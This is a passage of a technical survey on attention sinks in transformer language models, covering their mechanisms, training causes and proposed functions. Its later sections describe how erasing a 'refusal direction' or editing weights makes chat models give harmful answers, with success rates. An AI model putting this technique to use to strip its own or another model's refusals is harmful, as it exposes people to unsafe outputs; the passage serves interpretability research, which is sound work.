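A short key can receive the most attention, as this example with invented numbers shows. The head's queries and keys have 64 entries each, so it divides each dot product by 8. The query at the 64th token has length 20.

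| Attended token | Key length | Cosine with the query | Dot product | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 5 | 0.7 | 70 | 8.75 | 70% |
| Each of the 63 others | 15 | 0.1 | 30 | 3.75 | 0.5% |

The first token's key is a third as long as the others, but it gets the highest score because its cosine with the query is seven times as large. If its cosine were also 0.1, its score would be 1.25 and it would get only 0.13% of the attention. Its value vector is also short. If that vector has length 1 and the others have length 10, the first token adds a vector of length 0.7 to the head's output, whereas an ordinary token with the same attention weight would add one of length 7.

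A relevant token can still get more attention than the sink. If one of the 63 other tokens has a cosine of 0.25 instead of 0.1, its score rises to 9.375. It gets 57% of the attention, and the first token drops to 30%. The head now passes on a good deal of information, even though the sink's key and value haven't changed.

An experiment with different head sizes supports this geometric explanation. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and varied the number of entries per head while keeping the total across heads fixed. By Gu and colleagues' metric, the share of sink heads rose from 11.0% with 8 entries per head to 46.0% with 128 and 52.1% with 256. Larger heads have more room for a key that points away from all the ordinary keys.

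### Two circuits

Peng and colleagues call the route from the mask to the sink the P0-Sink Circuit, where P0 means position zero, the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit spans the first two layers. Attention mixes no other tokens into the first one, and the MLPs detect this and amplify it into a long vector with a fixed direction. Peng and colleagues tested the idea by removing the BOS token, repeating the first token and training new models. They did not switch off an attention layer or an MLP in a trained Llama to see whether the sink disappeared. The best causal evidence for the first step is therefore Li and colleagues' experiment with the mask, and the evidence for the MLPs' role in Llama is mainly observational.

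Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, did carry out such ablations, on the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Besides its learned position vectors, GPT-2 has another feature that Llama lacks: each head adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to every query. One part of the score for attending to token $j$ is then

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K),$$

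where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ and $W_K$ is the head's key matrix. This term doesn't depend on which token is attending, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ for the whole text.

For the first token, $\Delta_j$ is unusually large in most of the deeper layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace this to the first layer's MLP, the key matrices and the query bias. The MLP produces massive activations in entries 138, 378 and 447 of the first position's vector. The key matrices give these entries large weights, and the resulting key vector points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

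They tested the explanation on 300 texts of 40 tokens each, drawn from ordinary language, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention to the first token | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 | 3.0% |
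| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 6.2% |
| Swap the raw position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Zero the key weights for the three massive entries | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 100.0% |

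Both swaps took place in the output of the first layer's MLP, where the raw position signal no longer matters. Swapping position vectors at the input, however, has a strong effect. Gu and colleagues swapped the first and fifth position vectors in GPT2-XL, using texts of one repeated token. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, and 57.6% of heads had a sink at the fifth token instead.

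The table's results for models without MLPs or without position vectors are weaker evidence, because removing either badly damages the model, and that damage alone may weaken the sink. The narrower changes are more convincing, particularly the comparison between three massive entries and three random ones. Only the changes to the first position's own signal came close to removing the sink. With the query bias set to zero, 45% of the attention remained, and with the three massive entries cut off from the keys, 65% remained. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, which they haven't identified, must contribute to the sink in GPT-2.

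Llama has no query bias and no position vectors, so it cannot use the GPT-2 circuit in this form. The components the two models share don't appear to be essential either. Gu and colleagues trained a small model without position encoding, and 20% of its heads had a sink, compared with 18% in the same model with Llama's encoding. Sun and colleagues replaced every MLP with an additional attention layer, and the share of sink heads rose from 46.0% to 73.9%. Massive activations still appeared in that model but built up gradually over several layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that sinks form in different architectures from whatever components are available, presumably because sinks are useful to the model.

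An intervention that weakens the sink in one model may therefore do nothing in another. This makes it harder to test the role of sinks in refusal by switching off the same component in several model families.

### Position or the BOS token

In GPT-2, position determines where the sink forms. Setting the first token's embedding to zero leaves the sink almost exactly as strong. The evidence from newer models is less uniform. Peng and colleagues removed the BOS token from four newer models and counted sink heads, first across all layers and then from the third layer up.

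| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without | From layer 3, with BOS | From layer 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7% | 89.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3% | 79.5% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.1% | 89.8% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5% | 1.9% | 87.9% | 1.9% |

The Llama models lose some sink heads in the first two layers and then form the sink from position alone. An average over all layers hides this, which may be why *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reported a weaker sink after removing the BOS token. In Mistral, the sink at the first position nearly disappears, but its average loss, the negative log-probability of the actual next token, falls slightly from 2.44 to 2.39, whereas Llama-3.1-8B's rises from 2.66 to 2.79. The sink metric covers only the first position, so Mistral may have sinks elsewhere in the text.

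Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. They argue that because the first token is often out of reach in training, Mistral never learns to build a sink from position and relies on the BOS embedding. Two of Gu and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. Small models they trained with sliding windows and no BOS token still formed a sink at the first position when the window was large enough. Mistral-7B also formed sinks in most of its heads when they tested it on random tokens, which would not normally begin with a BOS token. The two groups may not have tested the same Mistral weights, since Peng and colleagues used version 0.3 and Gu and colleagues don't specify a version.

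Training can also attach the sink to a particular token. When Gu and colleagues put the same token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed at that token instead of at the first token. Either position or token identity can therefore be enough to determine where the sink forms, depending on the training data. Removing the BOS token from a prompt would largely remove the first-position sink in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but in a Llama 3 model it would mainly test the effect of an unfamiliar prompt format.

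### Whether massive activations are necessary

Li and colleagues treat massive activations as a step in the process that forces a sink to form. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), as Ran-Milo and colleagues summarise it, describes them as indispensable bias terms that concentrate attention on the tokens that have them. Both descriptions concern models that had already learned to use massive activations, so they leave open whether a transformer needs them to form a sink. Researchers can test this by training models in which such large activations cannot easily build up.

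Sun and colleagues did this by changing the normalisation in their model with 7 billion parameters.

| Normalisation | Sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each attention layer and MLP | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Additional step after each one | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Additional step, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
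| DynamicTanh | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |

DynamicTanh squashes each entry into a limited range independently, so one huge entry cannot push the others towards zero. The model with DynamicTanh had the most sink heads of the four models, and the first token was still the sink. Massive activations are therefore only one of the ways a transformer can learn to produce a sink.

Two further experiments support the same conclusion, but less directly. Gu and colleagues gave each head of a small model an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in 73% of heads, and the model developed no massive activations, but the new sink was not a token. Peng and colleagues reserved 16 entries of the residual stream for the first token and set them to zero for all other tokens. In a model with about a billion parameters, the share of sink heads rose from 54% to more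 than 71%, while the vectors at the first position became much shorter. This design builds in the separation between the first token and the rest, so the model doesn't have to learn it.

Even in a model that has massive activations, their size is a poor guide to the strength of its sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained their standard model without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, but the share of sink heads fell from 46.0% to 33.8%. With twice as much training data, the largest activation fell to 1,848 and the share of sink heads rose to 63.3%. So if harmful fine-tuning changed a model's massive activations, that alone would not show that its sinks had become stronger or weaker.

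## Why training produces sinks and what they do

Models of many designs learn to attend heavily to the first token, even though the objective of predicting the next token doesn't refer to it. Researchers have proposed at least three explanations. A sink may let a head contribute almost nothing, it may keep the vectors of different tokens from blending together, or it may carry information that later layers use.

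### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained a series of small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, and changed one condition at a time. In the standard set-up, they trained a model on 5 billion tokens from the Pile over 20,000 steps. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. By the end of training, 18% of heads had a sink at the first token.

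A lower learning rate delayed the sinks and left them weaker, even when the model trained for longer to compensate. The sinks also disappeared when there was too little training data. Gu and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of steps fixed but using as few as 50 million tokens, so the model went over the same text many times. The models trained on too little data also overfitted, but further evidence suggested that overfitting was not the reason the sinks disappeared.

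Weight decay had a large effect on the share of sink heads, which was 15% without it, 41% at a strength of 0.5 and practically zero at 5.0, where the decay had ruined the model. The model with 41% had a loss of 3.80, slightly worse than the standard model's 3.73, so more sinks don't necessarily make a better model.

A sink can function without a meaningful token. Gu and colleagues also replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, which is useless for predicting what follows, and the share of sink heads rose to 27%. When they made the first two tokens random, the sink mostly moved to the second, with 14% of heads there and 2% at the first.

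### Sinks as an off switch

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to can put its attention on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) calls such a head dormant and argues that the same head can be dormant on one text and active on another.

They first studied this in an artificial language with 64 characters. After most characters, the next one is random, with frequencies taken from a Shakespeare dataset. After three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a". A model can apply the random rule using only the current character, but to copy, it must attend to the previous one.

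Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with a single head and a single MLP on this language. At triggers, the head attended to the previous character. Everywhere else, it attended to the BOS token, which had the smallest value vector. When they set the head's output to zero, predictions after triggers became worse than guessing. Predictions after other characters stayed as good as before, which shows that the head was idle where it attended to the sink.

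A simplified version of the model shows why training would strengthen this pattern. Suppose the current character $v$ is not a trigger, $M$ characters follow the BOS token so far, and the head's score is $\alpha$ for the BOS token and 0 for every other token. The model's scores for the next character are then

$$\log p_v + \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+M}\,\beta + \frac{1}{e^{\alpha}+M}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k .$$

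The MLP supplies $\log p_v$, which is already the correct answer. The vector $\beta$ is the BOS token's value. In the last term, $M_k$ is how often character $k$ has occurred, $\xi_k$ is the size of its value, and $e_k$ is a vector with a 1 in entry $k$ and zeros elsewhere. This term is an error because it makes characters more probable just for having occurred before. Raising $\alpha$ shrinks the term by reducing the attention that the characters receive. With 20 characters, their combined share of the attention is 95% at $\alpha = 0$, 12% at $\alpha = 5$ and 0.7% at $\alpha = 8$.

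Guo and colleagues prove that if $\beta$ has the same fixed number in every entry, $\alpha$ grows roughly as $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ with training time $t$, so its growth slows but never stops. Ten times as much training adds about 1.15 to $\alpha$, which makes $e^\alpha$ about 3.2 times as large. If the attention is fixed at a high value, training pushes $\beta$ towards a vector with equal entries. Such a vector has no effect on the prediction, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement, since attention grows when the value vector has little effect on the prediction, and high attention reduces that effect further.

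The theorem also poses a problem for this explanation, because the loss reaches its minimum at any $\alpha$, even a low one, if the BOS token's value exactly cancels the error from the other characters. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this but note that their models still ended up with a large $\alpha$ in practice. This may be because the counts $M_k$ vary between texts, while the theorem treats them as fixed. One fixed vector cannot cancel the error for every set of counts, but a strong sink reduces the error whatever the counts are.

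The evidence from full-sized models is more limited. Guo and colleagues used public checkpoints from throughout OLMo-7B's training to track how the model processed the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop soon received more than 90% of the attention, and their value vectors shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This is consistent with mutual reinforcement, but the test covers only one layer and one short prompt.

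In Llama-2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 (counting from zero) attends to the sink on Wikipedia articles but not on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero clearly worsened the model's predictions on code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows a similar pattern. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the BOS token has the smallest value vector in that head and the apostrophe has the largest.

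Gu and colleagues ran a more direct test. They had already moved the sink to an extra learned key whose value vector was zero. They then trained more models in which that value was a fixed vector of a given length, so attending to the extra key changed the head's output.

| Length of the extra key's value | Sink at the extra key | Sink at the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
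| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% | 3.72 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% | 3.71 |

The models stopped using the extra key as a sink when attention to it had a strong side effect. They went back to using the first token, whose value they could learn to keep small. This is expected if the heads need somewhere to put attention without side effects.

If a head needs a sink because its weights must sum to 1, removing that constraint should remove the sink. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score $s$ separately into a weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A score of −5 gives a weight of 0.007, so when no token is relevant, a head can give all of them almost no weight. To count sinks, the researchers rescaled these weights to sum to 1.

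| Attention | Model size | Sink heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 60 million | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | 60 million | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, with weights forced to sum to 1 | 60 million | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Softmax | 1 billion | 45.1% | 3.07 |
| Sigmoid | 1 billion | 2.5% | 3.10 |

The third row rules out the sigmoid itself as the reason the sinks disappeared, because they returned when the weights had to sum to 1 again. Guo and colleagues got a matching result in their artificial language. Attention based on ReLU, which turns negative scores into zero, learned both rules there without forming a sink.

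A harder problem for the off-switch explanation is that some models have several sinks. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, point out that one token with a negligible value would be enough to switch off a head, so additional sinks later in a text seem unnecessary. Qwen3-32B, with its many secondary sinks, is an extreme case. Later sinks may fill in where the first one is weak, since the secondary sinks in Wong and colleagues' DeepSeek model appear where attention to the BOS token dips. But this match in timing doesn't show that the new sinks switch heads off.

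### Sinks as protection against over-mixing

The off switch explains why an individual head might go idle, but not why most heads in a large model would be nearly idle most of the time. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that large models need this idleness because too much attention between ordinary tokens would make their vectors too similar.

Each head adds an average of value vectors to the residual stream, and averages resemble each other more than the vectors that go into them. Over many layers, differences between tokens can fade. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, the vectors of all $n$ tokens end up close to their common mean:

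$$\left\|V^{(L)} - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}V^{(L)}\right\|_F < \Delta .$$

The rows of $V^{(L)}$ are the tokens' vectors after $L$ layers, and $\Delta$ is a small number. In a network with only attention layers, this distance shrinks exponentially with depth. Real transformers also have MLPs and a residual stream, so full collapse hardly occurs in them. A weaker form, representational collapse, occurs in long texts that end in a repeated token. The vectors of the last two tokens become nearly identical as the text before them grows.

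The paper measures mixing by how strongly the final vector of token $j$ reacts to a small change in the initial vector of token $i$. It derives an upper limit on this sensitivity. In the form that follows from the proof,

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^{L}\sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}, \qquad \bar{\alpha}^{(\ell)}_{ba} = \delta_{ab} + \sum_h \alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{ba}.$$

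A path is a route by which a change can travel from token $i$ to token $j$, moving from token $a$ to token $b$ in each layer. The factor for each step is the attention from $b$ to $a$, summed over all heads. If the change stays at the same token, the factor increases by 1 because the residual stream carries the vector forward ($\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a = b$ and 0 otherwise). The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can magnify a change.

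In a model with two layers and one head per layer, a change to the second token of a three-token text can reach the third token in either layer. If attention is even, the second token puts 1/2 of its attention on itself and the third puts 1/3 on each token. The two routes then contribute $\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{3}$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3}$ to the limit on the change's effect, about 0.94 in total. If both tokens instead put 90% of their attention on the first token, the second puts 0.1 on itself and the third puts 0.05 on each of the last two. This sink lowers the limit to $0.05\times1.05 + 1.1\times0.05$, or about 0.11, which is roughly a ninth of its value under even attention.

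The sum also shows why the first position suits a sink best. The first token cannot attend to later tokens, so a change in a later token cannot reach it and spread from there. A sink in the middle of a text would collect information from all the tokens before it and pass some of it on to later tokens.

The formula treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes its query and key and therefore the weights. It also gives only an upper limit on sensitivity, and the actual sensitivity could be far lower with or without a sink.

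The researchers therefore tested the idea in Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how much the vectors changed throughout the model. Without a BOS token, the change spread much more strongly and the attention patterns became smoother. But Gemma normally gets a BOS token, so removing it also gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, which may explain part of the effect.

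Training models from scratch avoids this problem. If long texts cause more mixing, models trained on longer texts should develop stronger sinks. The researchers trained models with about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each and varied only the length of the training texts. At 128 tokens there were practically no sinks, and the share of sink heads rose with length until it levelled off. The models reached similar losses. The result supports the prediction, but it doesn't separate the over-mixing explanation from the off-switch explanation, because a longer text also contains more tokens that are irrelevant to any given head, which makes a sink more useful for an idle head.

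The evidence on model size comes from the Llama 3.1 family. The paper counts heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds 0.8, a much stricter threshold than the usual 0.3.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

At the usual threshold, Peng and colleagues counted 94% of heads in the smallest of these models, which leaves little room for an increase. The trend fits the idea that deeper models need more protection, but the larger models also have wider layers and more heads per layer, so depth may not be the cause. Gu and colleagues compared five model families at the 0.3 threshold and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

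The last experiments concern data packing. Developers usually join all training documents into one long sequence and cut it into pieces of equal length, so a piece can begin in the middle of a document. Some also use a mask that keeps tokens from attending to other documents in the same piece. The researchers trained further models of 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, varying the mask and the use of the BOS token, and tested some of them with and without BOS.

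| Attention in training | BOS token in training | Input in the test | Sink heads | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole piece | None | Text only | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Whole piece | Always first | BOS token and text | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Whole piece | Always first | Text only | 0.1% | 7.56 |
| Same document | None | Text only | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| Same document | Before each document | BOS token and text | 83.3% | 2.67 |
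| Same document | Before each document | Text only | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Same document | Always first, visible to all | BOS token and text | 90.6% | 2.67 |
| Same document | Always first, visible to all | Text only | 0.0% | 7.78 |

If a model was trained with a BOS token always in the first position, removing the token eliminates the sink and leaves the model barely able to predict text. A model that saw the BOS token only at the start of documents still works without it, probably because many of its training sequences began with ordinary text. Mistral-7B-v0.3 fits neither pattern, since removing its BOS token nearly eliminated the sink at the first position without raising the loss.

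The researchers conclude that sinks form however the training documents are packed and that models use them to avoid over-mixing. The table supports the first claim better than the second. When attention was restricted to the same document, the share of sink heads ranged from 28% to 91% across models, while the loss stayed at 2.67. If strong sinks were necessary to prevent over-mixing, the model with 28% should have had a higher loss. The sharp rise in loss after removing the BOS token doesn't show that sinks are necessary either, because a trained model can depend on a part that another model can work without. Gu and colleagues' sigmoid models had almost no sinks and did about as well as softmax models, although a sigmoid head can also limit mixing by giving every token a low weight. The case that protection against over-mixing is necessary may be stronger for much deeper models and longer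 texts than these.

The off-switch and over-mixing explanations are compatible. The first describes how being idle helps a single head, and the second how having many idle heads helps the whole network. The paper describes the sink as a way to build heads that do approximately nothing by default. In both explanations, a head that attends more to the sink passes on less information from other tokens.

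### Sinks as carriers of information

Zhang and colleagues propose a different role for sinks, which they call "catch, tag, and release". A sink catches the attention of a group of tokens, and the head adds the sink's value vector to each of them. This shared vector tags the group so that a later layer can find it again. The sink's value vector must therefore be large enough for the tag to be recognisable, whereas a sink that acts as an off switch must have a value vector close to zero.

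They prove that a small transformer can use this mechanism to average the numbers that come after a separator somewhere in a list. Each number $x$ starts as the vector $(x, -1)$, and the separator starts as $(0, -s)$ with a large $s$. The table shows the calculation for the list 7, separator, 2, 4 with $s = 100$.

| Token | Initial vector | Vector after the first layer | Attention from the last token in the second layer |
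|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (7, −1) | (7, 0) | 0 |
| Separator | (0, −100) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 99) | 1/2 |
| 4 | (4, −1) | (4, 99) | 1/2 |

In the first layer, the tokens 2 and 4 give nearly all their attention to the separator and receive its value, (0, 100), as a tag. The token 7 comes before the separator and cannot attend to it, so it gets no tag. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all tokens with a large second entry and averages their first entries, which gives 3.

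The proof shows that the mechanism works for this task by describing one set of weights that solves it. It doesn't exclude other solutions, so it doesn't establish Zhang and colleagues' claim that averaging requires the mechanism.

Zhang and colleagues' evidence from a real model comes from Phi-3 Medium, where a prompt produced two sinks in one head of layer 3. They projected the attention outputs onto the few directions in which those outputs varied most and found that the tokens formed groups according to the sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17. Tagging would produce this pattern, but a simpler possible cause is the tokens' position in the text. Tokens can attend only to a sink that comes before them, so grouping them by sink also tends to group them by position. Layer 17 may distinguish the same passages for other reasons.

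Zhang and colleagues also compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods. One of them, OATS, stores each weight matrix as the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one, which is built from a small number of directions. In one head they examined, deleting the low-rank parts of the layer's query, key and value matrices removed the sinks. The other two methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, don't preserve such parts separately, and in another head they lost a sink that OATS kept. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three compressed models did about equally well when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model began to outperform the other two, while examples didn't improve the SparseGPT model's score.

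If sinks tag the separate examples in a prompt, losing the sinks would have this effect. But the compression methods change weights throughout the model, not just those that produce sinks, so OATS may have kept other things that help a model learn from examples. To isolate the effect of the sinks, one would have to remove the tags and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Guo and colleagues' OLMo test also provides evidence against large values in later sinks. The value vector of the full stop shrank along with that of the first token, although the full stop was a later sink of the kind that Zhang and colleagues wanted to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the off switch describes the sink at the first token and that tagging describes the sinks that depend on the text, so they don't reject the earlier explanations.

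The causal mask supports this division, since it keeps information about the input out of an ordinary BOS token. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tried to make use of the attention that this token receives. While the model reads the prompt, their method lets the BOS token attend to the entire prompt in one chosen layer. Its output there becomes a weighted average of all the prompt's value vectors:

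$$O_{\text{BOS}} = \sum_j A_{\text{BOS},j}\,V_j .$$

All other tokens keep the usual mask, and the model's weights don't change. From the next layer on, later tokens can draw on this summary whenever they attend to the BOS token. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. The gains are small, about the size of the standard deviations that Zhu and colleagues report, but all four models improved.

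Other attempts to store context in the sink have had mixed results. SinkTrack adds features from outside the model to the first token's vector. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score from 72.6% to 73.9% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 77.3% to 74.6%. They used SinkTrack's published settings without adjusting them to each model, which may have put it at a disadvantage. They also mention an earlier method, OutRo, for which relaxing the mask alone brought marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

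These experiments show that a model can use information placed at the first position, but not that models normally store any there. Zhu and colleagues found that once the BOS token carried information about the prompt, it received less attention and the prompt's content received more. Gu and colleagues' models likewise moved attention away from the extra key when its value was large. Both results support the off-switch explanation of the ordinary sink at the first token.

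### What a change in sink attention means

Suppose a head puts a share $w$ of its attention on the sink and the rest on tokens whose average value vector is (10, 0). When $w$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the change in the head's output depends on the sink's value vector.

| Sink's value vector | Output at $w = 0.6$ | Output at $w = 0.8$ | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (4, 0.6) | (2, 0.8) | Falls from 4.0 to 2.2 |
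| (0, 10) | (4, 6) | (2, 8) | Rises from 7.2 to 8.2 |

If the sink's value vector is small, the head contributes about half as much as before. If it is large, the head contributes slightly more, and most of its output now comes from the sink. The sink value rises by the same amount in both cases because it measures only attention.

The same ambiguity affects sink divergence. Suppose a head has a higher sink value on harmful answers than on refusals. If the sink acts as an off switch, the head is less active while the model writes harmful answers, so it might help produce refusals or respond to something else in them. If the sink carries information, the head might instead add a signal that makes a harmful answer more likely, and weakening its attention to the sink would remove that signal.

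The second reading is limited for a BOS token that opens every conversation, because the token's value vector is fixed and a head can vary only how much of it to add. A sink inside the user's message can attend to the words before it, so its value vector can depend on the request.

Measuring the length of the sink's value vector in these heads would help distinguish the two readings. A stronger test would follow Guo and colleagues' experiment with code and Wikipedia. Researchers could set a head's output to zero while the model processes harmful answers and then refusals, and compare how much its predictions change. Zeroing a dormant head would change the predictions little on texts where its sink value is high.

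## How a refusal is computed and where a sink can affect it

Zeroing a head shows how much a model depends on it, but not whether the head pushed the model towards or away from refusing. To measure that, researchers need a quantity inside the model that changes when the model is about to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found one in the residual stream, and the later studies in this section build on it.

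### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the template tokens after the instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer. For each of these positions $i$ and each layer $l$, they averaged the vectors for the harmful instructions ($\mu$) and for the harmless ones ($\nu$) and took the difference:

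$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)} .$$

Each position and layer yields one candidate vector. The researchers tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind, using two interventions:

$$x' = x + r, \qquad x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x).$$

The first adds the vector to every token at the layer it came from, which should cause refusals. The second erases the vector's direction from every token at every layer, which should prevent them. The researchers kept the candidate that best caused and prevented refusals while having little effect on the model's other behaviour. The refusal direction $\hat r$ is this vector scaled to length 1.

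Suppose each vector has only two entries, the harmful average is (4, 3), and the harmless average is (1, −1). Then $r$ is (3, 4), which has length 5, and $\hat r$ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request with the vector (5, 2) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 along the refusal direction. Erasing the direction leaves (2.24, −1.68), whose component along it is zero. Adding $r$ to a harmless request with the vector (1, −2) gives (4, 2) and raises its component from −1 to 4.

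In tests on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, the unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the direction made them refuse far less and give unsafe answers, while adding the vector made them refuse harmless instructions too.

Results from an equivalent edit to the weights are less uniform. On 159 harmful requests, the edit raised the share of harmful answers from 7.0% to 79.2% in Qwen 7B. In the edited Llama-2 7B, the share was 79.9% without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but 22.6% with the model's default one. Something other than this single direction must still have kept Llama-2 from giving harmful answers. The edit did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU knowledge test after the edit and 79.9% before.

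The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead. A component that raises it may therefore be detecting a harmful request without determining how the model answers. A BOS token that opens every conversation has the same activation whatever the request, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests would be zero.

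### More than one direction

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete questions, unsupported requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that called for a refusal or that models tend to refuse by mistake, and 32 harmless prompts.

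The directions differ considerably. In Gemma-2-9B, a typical pair has a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are almost at right angles. Directions for safety refusals resemble each other more than they resemble the directions for refusing incomplete or impossible requests.

Adding any of the 11 vectors nevertheless had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the vector. Differences between vectors can't show up when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ. A vector from requests that treat the model as a person produced answers about not being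 human, while one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

The differences between directions matter more when the researchers erase the directions. The table gives the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that the model no longer refused after the erasure.

| Direction erased | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
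| Help with crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which says refusals of safety prompts collapse once the safety direction is removed. The effect in that row also looks weak compared with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who tested the same Qwen and Llama models. They drew their harmful instructions from four datasets, so their direction may be closer to the mixture in the last row. Either way, how well a direction works depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it.

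Joad and colleagues explain the shared effect with sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's vector as a sum of a few learned features. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one style or subject. Steering along any refusal direction would then amplify the shared features. A head's effect on refusal can therefore be small along one direction and larger along another, so research on sinks can miss the effect if it measures only one direction.

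### Attention early, MLPs late

Finding a refusal direction in the residual stream does not show which parts of the model produce that direction. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared what attention layers and MLPs add to the stream in 18 pairs of models, each a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

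The researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each attention layer and each MLP to find where in the model harmful prompts can be distinguished from harmless ones. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaged over layers, attention outputs scored higher than MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest gap in the early layers. Adding the early attention outputs to the residual stream also made the two kinds of prompt easier to separate there, but adding the MLP outputs did not.

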